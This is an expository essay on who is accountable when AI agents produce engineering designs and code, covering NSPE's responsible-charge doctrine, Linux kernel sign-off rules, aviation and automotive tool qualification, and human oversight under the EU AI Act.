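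The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership society, so its ethics board can interpret the society's code but can't take away a licence. The code forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects they aren't competent in, or plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control.

### A checked report and a barely checked design

In this case, a client hired an environmental engineer, Engineer A, for two jobs at the same site. One was to write a report on an organic compound that had raised concern as a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data Engineer A had been following for over a year. The other was to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired.

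Engineer A fed the client's information into an AI program and got a first draft of the report after a few prompts. They checked the key facts against journal articles, searched the web to make sure the phrasing didn't match existing text, and made small changes. For the plans, they used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that they hadn't used before. They gave the result only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. They sealed the work and didn't mention the AI.

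The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked important safety features that local regulations required. The client noticed these problems after the engineer's own check had missed them.

The board answered three questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was it ethical to write the report with AI, given the thorough check? | Partly. Engineer A was competent and verified the text, but shared the client's private information without permission and left out required technical citations. |
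| Was it ethical to produce the design documents with AI, given the high-level review? | Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing the documents without having kept responsible charge was. |
| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. |

On the first question, the board reasoned that uploading the client's data to an open-source AI interface practically placed it in the public domain. This reasoning is doubtful as a general rule, because an engineer can run open-source software on their own computer without sending data anywhere. The board's concern is valid for any tool that sends the data to an outside company.

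The second answer matters most for AI agents. The board did not consider Engineer A incompetent. It contrasted the case with an older one about a CD-ROM for designing construction projects. The CD-ROM's advertising told engineers who had never designed a highway to click on "Highways", and the engineer who bought it had no experience in the field. Engineer A knew enough to notice the missing safety features but did not look closely enough to see them.

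### Responsible charge

NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". The licensed engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control those who do. Reviewing already prepared documents without involvement in the design does not satisfy the definition.

The board compares directing an AI tool with directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it. This permits extensive use of AI, since interns also prepare calculations and drawings that someone else seals. But an intern works slowly enough for the engineer to discuss the design as it develops, while an agent may finish before any discussion takes place.

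The board seems to apply its definition unevenly. Engineer A supplied the information for both the report and the plans, and the AI program delivered each as a complete draft. The board still found that the report, which Engineer A reviewed afterwards, remained under Engineer A's direction and control. The report differed from the plans in how well Engineer A checked it, but the definition emphasises taking part in the work.

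One practical reason to be stricter about plans is that missing safety features are hard to spot. A reviewer can compare each statement in a report with a source, but will notice that a drawing lacks a safety feature only if they know it should be there.

### North Carolina's rule as a checklist

A binding North Carolina rule already bars engineers from sealing work unless they were in responsible charge of it. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's licensing board explains how to comply when AI is involved.

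Suppose a town orders a footbridge. An agent reads the brief, chooses a steel truss, decides on the loads, sizes the beams and draws the plans overnight. An engineer reads the plans the next day and seals them.

| What North Carolina expects of the engineer | Does the engineer who only signs at the end comply? |
|---|---|
| Reviews and supervises the work in progress as well as the final product | No |
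| Has and uses the authority to change, reject or approve throughout development | Only at the end |
| Verifies the input data and controls any changes to it | Only by checking before the run |
| Knows the project's scope, needs and limits, and can answer questions about the decisions | Possibly, after long study |
| Can reproduce the output without AI | Possibly |
| Is already competent in the field | Possibly |
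| Keeps records of calculations, inputs, outputs and checks | Yes, if the agent logs its work |
| Accepts full responsibility | Yes |

The last two items, the log and the signature, are the easiest to satisfy and provide the least evidence of whether the bridge is safe. A company could collect a complete log and a signature for every design even if no engineer had worked on any of them.

Records still matter to engineers who did take part. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the North Carolina board, reminds them that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. An engineer who discussed every load with the town but wrote nothing down may find responsible charge hard to prove.

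The demand that an engineer be able to reproduce the work without AI could mean only that they must be able to repeat the calculations, for example by putting the bridge into ordinary structural software. They could then accept an unusual truss that an agent found among thousands of candidates. It could also mean that they must be able to arrive at the same design unaided, in which case they would have to reject the truss unless they could have found it themselves. Either way, the guidelines also say that the engineer must be able to fully understand the results, which would rule out anything resembling the unexplained radio chips.

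### When an agent completes every phase alone

The engineer who only reviews the finished bridge plans, however carefully, does not have responsible charge under NSPE's definition or North Carolina's rule. This distinction may look like a formality, because a good final review should find a weak beam.

But suppose the town clears snow from its bridges with a small plough, and nobody mentioned this in the brief. The agent designs for a crowd of pedestrians, and every beam passes. An engineer involved from the start would probably have asked the town what else crosses the bridge. An engineer who arrives at the end sees consistent drawings and calculations that leave out the plough. They might still think of it, but by then the work looks finished, and accounting for the plough would mean redesigning the bridge.

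An engineer can be in responsible charge without approving every step. For the footbridge, the engineer could write the constraints, agree on the loads with the town, choose among the agent's concepts, and then examine the details before sealing the plans. The agent that designed a radio transmitter from familiar circuits similarly stopped for approval at several stages. In the wind foundation project, by contrast, the submitting engineer could have skipped every optional stop.

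NSPE's definition lets "others" make decisions under the engineer's supervision, and it is legally unclear whether "others" can include software. The comparison with an intern suggests that the ethics board would accept software, but a state board or court could disagree.

### The Linux kernel's human sign-off

Software has its own version of the seal. Each change submitted to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones and servers worldwide, carries a "Signed-off-by" line. With this line, the submitter certifies their right to contribute the code under the project's licence.

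The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only people can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing rules, and take full responsibility for it. Only a person may send a bug report or fix. The agent must also say if it could not build or test a fix, because maintainers were wasting time on unverified work. A similar rule would suit a design agent, which could list the loads it had not simulated.

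The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to accept, may ask for an explanation or extra testing, and may reject a patch without detailed review if the submitter cannot defend it.

This standard is looser than responsible charge because a person may take over after the agent has written the whole patch, and the submitter needs no licence. But the kernel project also requires review by somebody else, which the seal alone doesn't. In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, posted patches that Claude Code had written under his direction. He ran the performance tests himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that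 depends on the order in which operations run. The patches needed somebody else's review even though Torvalds had both competence and control.

### Must an engineer disclose the use of AI?

In Case 24-2, the ethics board gives two answers on whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, it says that AI "fundamentally shaped" the report and the plans, and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it compares AI with other design software and finds no professional or ethical duty to disclose it unless the contract says otherwise. It still recommends that engineers consider disclosure.

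Disclosing AI use helps the client decide how closely to check the plans. This is a better reason to disclose than the argument from credit, which is weak because a drafting tool has no reputation to protect. If Engineer A had admitted to using an unfamiliar AI tool and reviewing its plans only briefly, the client could have asked for a proper review before accepting them. A client who wants this information can require it in the contract, and under the board's conclusion the engineer would then have to disclose it.

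The Linux kernel documentation once set a general duty to disclose AI use, asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. In July 2026, the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, arguing that contributors followed the rule inconsistently, that the tags advertised AI companies for free, and that nobody had a clear use for the information. At a meeting in October, the maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, and the documentation no longer contains it.

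Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes to a recent version of Linux carried a tag disclosing AI use, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Incomplete tagging can mislead reviewers who take a missing tag to mean that no AI was used. If half of all changes involved AI but only 10% were tagged, 40 of every 90 untagged changes, or 44%, would be AI-assisted.

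LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects appear later, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. That is a real loss, although tagging one in five AI-assisted changes wouldn't have reliably identified the source either. The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the guidelines on generated content ask for the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts affected, and how the contributor tested the result.

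For engineering plans, a record of who did and who checked each part would be more useful than a statement that the firm used AI, which may soon be true of almost every plan. For example, a client could act on a note that an agent sized a footbridge's beams, the engineer set the loads, and nobody has checked the welds yet.

### Newer positions from engineering bodies

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose members are the US licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025 (NCEES, 2025). The council leaves ultimate responsibility with licensed professionals and asks them to check AI outputs independently before using them. It also wants the methods, data sources and assumptions behind AI results documented clearly enough for somebody to verify them.

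The statement encourages the boards to write their own rules, and they are moving at different speeds. North Carolina had already published its guidelines. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the council's statement on to licensed engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board sent it out because it had noticed a national increase in plans and technical analyses generated with AI. In May, PEGNL, the regulator for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, issued its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which supports responsible and transparent use.

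These positions mostly restate existing duties, which is sensible, but they focus on the individual engineer's duty to stay in control and include little about the people who build the tools or run the firms. In a separate position statement, NSPE proposes that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety be held to the same standards as licensed engineers. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) argues that engineering firms have to manage the capability of the whole organisation as well as the technology.

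### Enforcement so far

The best-documented case of enforcement against unreviewed AI work comes from drug manufacturing. In a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that a Michigan company had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records and had not properly reviewed the documents. The FDA treated the inadequate review as a violation of the rules on the quality unit, the part of a drug company that must approve such documents.

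Inspectors also found that the company had distributed products without first showing that its manufacturing process reliably yields products of the required quality, a step called process validation. The company replied that it had not known the law required this because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA cited this as an example of overreliance on AI. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for these tasks.

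The letter is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a company whose only fault was careless use of AI. Inspectors had also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had sold products without testing them for harmful microorganisms, so the FDA would very probably have acted without the AI documents. But the letter shows that "the agent didn't tell us" is no defence, and that a regulator can require a named human check without a system of seals.

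Evans's presentation mentions no engineer disciplined for sealing unreviewed AI plans. It does report that fraudulent seals are rising nationally, often on work ordered from freelancers online, and that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. It also reports that 40% of the North Carolina board's cases came from the public and 12% from the board itself, so an unreviewed plan may go unpunished until somebody like Engineer A's client notices a fault.

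### Can one person answer for the whole system?

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The first is the problem of "many hands", in which no single person seems to have caused a failure because a large group built the system. The second is that people treat software bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault. The third is that people blame the computer. The fourth is that software makers claim ownership of their products while their licences disclaim liability for the harm those products cause.

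All four could apply to the footbridge. The town wrote an incomplete brief, one company trained the language model, another connected it to the structural software, and the engineer sealed the result. The seal addresses the problem of many hands by making one named person responsible, and that person can't then blame the computer. It does nothing about the software makers' disclaimers. Product liability addresses part of that problem, but a licensing board has no power over a company that only supplies a tool.

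Naming one person can also be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there misjudged the state of a valve partly because a control panel light showed that the signal to close it had been sent, and they took this to mean that it had closed.

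If an engineer has only twenty minutes to check and seal an AI agent's plans for a bridge, and the bridge later fails, the firm can point to the engineer's signature, and the engineer can truthfully say that nobody could have checked the plans in that time. Automation bias makes a missed fault even more likely.

Engineers who are held accountable for AI-assisted plans must also have authority, time and information. Licensing rules already give them a good deal of authority. North Carolina requires the engineer to be able to change or reject the work throughout its development. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must notify the authorities as well as the employer or client. Evans adds that the rules of conduct bind engineering firms as well as individuals, so a firm can't leave all the responsibility to the engineer.

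Information depends mostly on the agent's audit trail, which for the footbridge should include the assumed loads and anything the agent couldn't test.

The rules are weakest on review time, since neither NSPE's definition nor North Carolina's guidelines limits how many plans an engineer may seal in a week. A firm could give one engineer full authority over twenty bridges designed by agents, with an excellent log for each, and still not leave enough time to review them properly. The engineer would then have to refuse some of the work, or the firm would have to slow the agents down. Engineers have a duty to refuse, but that is hard to do when their employer has already promised the plans to a client.

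This also suggests that blame for a failure should depend on the conditions of the review. If the engineer had two days to review the footbridge, knew that the calculation covered only pedestrians and never asked about other traffic, they should answer for the omission of the plough. If the firm allowed twenty minutes and supplied only the drawings, the managers who arranged this should answer too, though the engineer would still have been wrong to seal the plans.

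### Products without a seal

Much product engineering involves no licence or seal. Many US states have an industrial exemption for engineers who design products for a manufacturer that employs them. The bicycle pedal can therefore go on sale without a licensed engineer seeing it. Its head of development signs an internal release form, and no state board will ask whether they directed the work.

The pedal company could still adopt North Carolina's checklist as its own procedure. The head of development would approve the load cases before the agent started, keep a record of the decisions, and be able to recalculate the stress in the axle without the agent. The company would also have to give that person the power to refuse a release.

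A company procedure is easier to abandon than a state rule. A licensed engineer who refuses to seal a plan can tell their employer that signing it would put their licence at risk. The head of development can appeal only to company policy, and the managers who want the pedal in the shops by spring can change that policy.

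## Aircraft and car software: when a tool's output may go unchecked

A company procedure like the pedal maker's could also state which checks people may skip on an agent's work. Aviation has had rules on this since at least 1992, and the car industry since 2011. Engineers wrote them for conventional tools, such as programs that turn diagrams into code, but the same principle applies to agents. The less people check a tool's output, the more evidence they need that the tool works.

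### Aviation: check the output or qualify the tool

Companies that write software for aircraft normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools they use. In its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts both documents as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the safety regulations.

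Safety engineers give each program a level based on the harm its failure could do. A failure at Level A could destroy the aircraft, while one at Level D would have only minor effects. At higher levels, developers must do more to show that the program is correct, such as comparing the code with its requirements and testing it.

A company needs formal evidence that it can trust a tool, called tool qualification, if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim from DO-178C, which is "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool replaces. Most projects use many tools that need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of the compiler, which translates source code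 into instructions the computer can run. Developers' tests of the finished program also check the compiler's output.

If a tool does need qualification, the required level depends on what its errors could do. A program that generates flight code from diagrams falls under criterion 1 because it can insert an error into the aircraft, while one that checks whether code follows a coding standard falls under criterion 3 because it can only miss an error.

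Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose result the company also uses to justify dropping other checks. Suppose an analysis tool shows that a program never divides by zero, and the company then skips the tests with zero as an input. Any mistake in the analysis now matters more. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that DO-178C relies on several checks in a row so that one can catch what another missed.

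The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest. The FAA's circular sets out this correspondence:

| What the tool can do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
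| Only miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool must meet 76 objectives at tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) but only 14 at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. At TQL-5 the tool is treated as a black box, so the company needs no evidence of how it was built. At TQL-4, someone must describe everything the tool does and verify that it works as described. A company without this evidence can still qualify a checking tool at TQL-5, Pothon notes, but it must keep the other checks.

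### Cars: the chance of catching the error

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, takes a slightly different route in part 8. The company first decides whether a fault in the tool could affect safety. If it could not, the tool impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. The company then judges how likely it is that somebody or something would prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2 and anything less TD3. The two judgments set the tool confidence level (TCL), as the software company itemis explains:

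| Impact and detection | Result |
|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| TI2 and TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| TI2 and TD2 | TCL2, qualification |
| TI2 and TD3 | TCL3, qualification with the highest rigour |

Siemens describes TCL1 as a high confidence level, whereas Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* describes it as a low one. Bagnara means the confidence that the company needs in the tool itself, which is low at TCL1 because other checks would catch the tool's errors. The level applies to one use of the tool in one chain of work, so the same tool can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another.

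At TCL2 or TCL3, a company can rely on a documented history of use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, tests against the project's needs, or proof that the developer followed a safety standard. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on the function's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation levels run in the opposite order, with A the strictest.

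### An agent writes a rate limiter

Suppose an agent writes code that limits how fast a motor can turn. The motor could move an aircraft's elevator, the flap that points the nose up or down, or turn a car's front wheels. The requirement allows 20 degrees per second, and the code runs 100 times a second, so the motor may move by at most 0.2 degrees each time. The agent's code cuts larger positive steps to 0.2 degrees but does not limit negative steps, so the motor can still turn too fast in the other direction.

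At first the company verifies everything. An engineer compares the code with the requirement, somebody who did not write the code tests the motor in both directions, and they find the fault. Later the company decides that the agent has become reliable and stops reviewing and testing its code.

| | Aircraft elevator, Level A | Car steering, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Company verifies every output | No qualification | TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, no qualification |
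| Company stops verifying | Criterion 1, TQL-1, all 76 objectives | TI2 and TD3 give TCL3, qualification with the highest rigour |

The agent and its code are the same in both rows. A good record doesn't exempt the agent from qualification in either industry, although in the car industry a documented record could be part of the evidence.

The two schemes differ more if the company drops only part of the verification. A car maker that stops reviewing the code but keeps the tests might argue for TD2, and so for TCL2. In aviation, dropping the code review may be enough to require TQL-1. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of a code generator that requires TQL-1 because nobody compares its code with the diagrams.

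Both schemes also depend on verification that works. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of hidden faults, so a car maker would need more than a reviewer's approval to justify TD1. Tests that the same agent wrote would not help much either, because an agent that did not handle negative steps in the code may not test for them. Aviation's exemption also requires verification that is independent of the tool.

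### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Qualification starts from a description of what the tool should do. For a program that turns diagrams into code, the developer can write that a block for adding two signals becomes a line that adds two variables, and then test each kind of block. The developer also lists the ways the tool can fail and how it should respond. Nobody can write such a list for a language model that accepts any English sentence as a requirement. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), similarly says that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be difficult to describe fully through requirements.

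A language model can also write a different rate limiter each time it receives the same request, just as the wind foundation agent's replanning could vary between runs. At a workshop in June 2026, an engineer from the software company Wind River said that AI results are probabilistic and poorly matched to the predictability expected in qualification (Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*). Fixing the model's settings can reduce this variation, but even a model that repeats its answer exactly may produce different code if someone rewords the requirement.

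Updates are also a problem, because the company has to analyse what each change to a qualified tool affects. The developer of a diagram tool can name the blocks that changed, but retraining a language model may alter its response to any request. A company could keep using one version on its own computers, but it would miss later improvements.

Testing can't easily make up for these problems. By the same arithmetic as for the radio chips, even if a company tested 3,000 of an agent's functions and found no faults, the agent could still make a fault in almost one function in 1,000. A flight program with 5,000 functions could therefore contain several faults, and the company would have to repeat the tests after an update.

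The methods in ISO 26262 run into the same difficulties. Updating a model makes its history of use less relevant, and few model developers are likely to open their whole training process to a car maker. Testing the agent against the project's needs is more promising if its task is narrow. If it only chose the numbers in a ready-made rate limiter, testers could cover most of what it might do. So it may be possible to qualify a language model, but it would probably have much less freedom than the agents that companies use now.

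Charrier concludes that people have to stay in the loop until the standard changes.

### Letting simpler tools do the checking

A company doesn't have to qualify the agent if it can qualify the tool that checks the agent's work. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. A checker for coding standards needs only TQL-5, so the company has to meet 14 objectives instead of 76. Qt markets its code analyser, Axivion, on this basis. AI assistants can use Axivion's findings, but the analysis itself uses no AI, so companies can qualify it.

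These checkers are useful because DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding standards, whether a person or a tool writes the code. They might not find the fault in the rate limiter, though, because code that ignores negative steps can still follow those standards.

A proof checker could find the fault in the rate limiter. The agent would write the code along with a formal proof that no step exceeds 0.2 degrees in either direction. The proof checker, a fairly small program, would then check whether every line of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. How the agent found the proof doesn't matter, because a wrong proof fails the check, and the faulty rate limiter would have no valid proof.

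The proof checker writes no flight code, so the worst it can do is miss an error. At Level A, the checker would need TQL-5 if the company used the proof only to replace comparing the code with this requirement, and TQL-4 if the company also used the proof to skip tests. Both levels are far less demanding than TQL-1, which the agent would need.

A company that drops the tests, however, needs another way to check the compiler. The proof is about the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's translation of it. The tests checked the finished program, so nobody had to qualify the compiler.

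A proof also can't show that the requirement is right. If somebody wrote 2 degrees instead of 0.2, the agent could prove that its code respects a limit ten times too high. DO-178C leaves the engineers responsible for the whole system to judge whether the software requirements are right. Reading one requirement takes less time than reading 200 lines of code, but reviewers can still miss mistakes. In an experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions.

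An agent might also write the checker. Under aviation's rules, if a company uses a second tool to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, it must either verify the second tool's output or have the second tool qualified (Forum for Aeronautical Software). A company therefore couldn't let an agent write a TQL-4 proof checker and then use the checker unexamined. At TQL-5, an agent could write the checker as long as the checker passed its own tests.

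### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Most of the regulators' work on AI concerns systems that operate during a flight, such as a program that recognises a runway in a camera image. When AI helps write the aircraft's software instead, the result is ordinary code, which engineers can read and test before the aircraft takes off.

In November 2025, EASA proposed rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). EASA treats AI-based tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027, according to slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

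EASA gave its clearest position on tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. It says an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This essentially applies the existing principle to AI. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The paper doesn't single out generative AI or explain how to qualify a language model, and it is a contribution to international discussion that is not binding.

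The FAA does not seem to have taken a comparable position on generative AI as a development tool. Its June 2025 policy forbids FAA staff to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision (AIN (2025)), but the policy doesn't apply to companies that develop aircraft. An earlier FAA roadmap, which covers AI in aircraft and their operation, advises treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly.

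New Zealand's aviation authority has come closest to addressing physical design. Its presentation *AI Considerations* (Ray, 2026) lists the generative design of lighter structures among the possible uses of AI. It advises companies to treat AI as another design tool under their existing approval, have qualified people independently verify and validate the result, record the model's version and settings, and repeat the validation if the model changes. It also warns that "the tool suggested it" can become a rationale for a decision. The advice comes from slides, not rules, but a pedal company could follow most of it today.

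Standards bodies are still working on more detailed answers. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE planned to publish at the end of 2026. That standard may offer little help with qualifying a coding agent, because EUROCAE's *WG-114* describes the group's main task as supporting aeronautical systems that use AI.

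### Slow, costly and proportionate

Drone makers have complained that tool qualification limits which tools they can use and restrains innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, replies that DO-330 makes qualification look more daunting than it is. Most tools that need qualification are at TQL-5, the least demanding level, and many suppliers sell ready-made evidence. The effort also grows with the harm a software failure could cause. For example, a code generator needs TQL-1 for Level A software but only TQL-4 for Level D.

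Semiconductor Engineering reports a similar misunderstanding in the car industry. A company may use a TCL2 or TCL3 tool as long as it qualifies the tool, but many people think every tool must reach TCL1.

This approach works well for conventional tools but less well for agents. Even at Level D, a company that doesn't check an agent's code must qualify the agent to TQL-4, which requires someone to describe all of the agent's functions. That is hard to do for a language model, however little harm the software can do. The company will usually have to verify everything the agent writes, so it saves time on writing code but not on reviewing it.

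The company can still use proportionality to choose where to start. It could assign an agent to software whose failure has no effect on safety, or let it draft tests that an engineer reviews. A drone maker with few engineers may find even this restrictive, but cheaper verification would probably help it more than an exemption for the agent, because the company would also catch mistakes its own people make.

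### Extending the idea to a pedal

Nothing in DO-330 limits it to software for aircraft. Pothon explains that another field can adopt it by declaring that it applies, defining its own criteria and deciding which qualification level each case requires. For the pedal, the criteria might work like this:

| How the company uses the tool | Possible mistake | Closest aviation category |
|---|---|---|
| An agent designs the axle, and an engineer and a test rig check it | The axle is too thin, but the checks can reveal it | No qualification |
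| An agent designs the axle, and nobody checks its stress report | An axle that is too thin goes into production | Criterion 1 |
| The company skips the rig test because a simulation looks good | The simulation misses a weakness | Criterion 2 |
| A program searches drawings for sharp corners | The program misses a corner | Criterion 3 |

Somebody would first have to rank parts by the harm they can do, from a crooked logo, which harms nobody, to a broken pedal axle, which can throw a rider into traffic. The industry would also need to agree on a list of checks for each rank. In aviation, DO-178C lists the objectives, so everyone can name the step that a tool replaces. Two pedal companies may test their axles quite differently, so they don't yet share a definition of a required check. Agreement would be easier for stents and wind turbine foundations because regulators or classification societies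 already specify much of the evidence.

Mechanical design is a harder problem because it has no real counterpart to the proof checker. An engineer can verify the stress in a round axle with a short formula, and a company could easily qualify a program that does the same. But an irregular bracket needs a finite-element simulation, and the result depends on the load, the material data and how the parts touch. Specialists can qualify the simulation program for a range of uses, but this wouldn't reveal that an agent had applied the rider's weight in the wrong place, so a person would still have to set or check the load case.

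A test on one copy of a flight program applies to every copy because they are identical, but pedal axles vary with the steel and the machine that cuts them. Testing finished axles from several batches checks both the design and the factory, much as testing a finished program checks both the code and the compiler. A company that wants to trust its agent with fewer checks should therefore drop these tests last.

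## European product law: who is liable when an AI-designed product fails

Suppose a company that makes water pumps drops those tests too early. An AI agent redesigns a pump's cast housing to save metal. The pump runs at 8 bar, and the agent thins the wall until the simulated housing only just withstands 16 bar. An engineer releases the design after a short review, a foundry casts the housings, and the first pumps go on sale in the EU in March 2027. At a plant nursery, a valve shuts quickly while water is rushing through the pipe. The pressure jumps to 25 bar, the housing bursts, and a fragment injures a gardener's eye.

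The AI Act regulates AI systems, the Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements that the pump must meet before sale, and the Product Liability Directive determines who has to compensate the gardener.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, the provider of such a system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. If the article applied to the pump company's agent, it would mean roughly this:

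| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the pump housing |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | The engineer knows that the agent simulated only steady pressure |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The engineer knows that twenty good designs in a row make the next one easy to trust |
| Interpret the output correctly | The engineer sees that "safety factor 2" refers to 8 bar |
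| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The engineer can restore the thicker wall |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The engineer can halt the run |

The engineer would have benefited most from knowing what the simulation left out. A stop button would have been little use, because the agent had finished its work before anyone reviewed it, and a flaw in a drawing is repeated in every housing cast from it.

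Article 14 obliges the provider to make oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", but sets no minimum time for a review. Deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system, have a separate duty to assign people to oversee it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of responsibility, arguing that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. At the pump company, for example, the provider can warn the engineer against trusting the agent too much, but the employer decides whether the engineer has ten minutes or two days for the review.

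None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the AI Act and to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

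### Is a design agent a high-risk system?

An AI agent that designs products is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act classifies AI connected with regulated products as high-risk when it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

A safety component is "a component of a product or of an AI system" that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the system must be, or be intended to be, part of the product. The agent that designed the pump's housing is not part of the pump. The second condition isn't met either, because the maker of an ordinary pump may assess it without a third party.

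A paragraph that the EU added in July could support including design agents in the high-risk category. It counts "AI systems the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" as safety components. Read alone, that wording covers an agent that designs a wall too thin. The draft guidelines also extend the high-risk category to systems that "control or influence hazardous processes" and to AI supplied separately from the product, for example as a remote service.

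This reading is weak. The new paragraph limits an exception for AI that only improves things like comfort or efficiency, and the definition still covers only components. The EU also amended the definition because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. The Commission's examples of dangerous failures, such as lift doors that close on somebody or a lane assistant that steers into another car, all involve AI that operates while the product is in use.

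Lawyers have disagreed about how broad the high-risk category should be, but that dispute has not been mainly about design tools. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the category broadly. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, says that aerospace companies already use AI for design, but links high-risk status to AI inside the aircraft or the production equipment. The guidelines are a draft and don't bind the courts, so a different interpretation remains possible.

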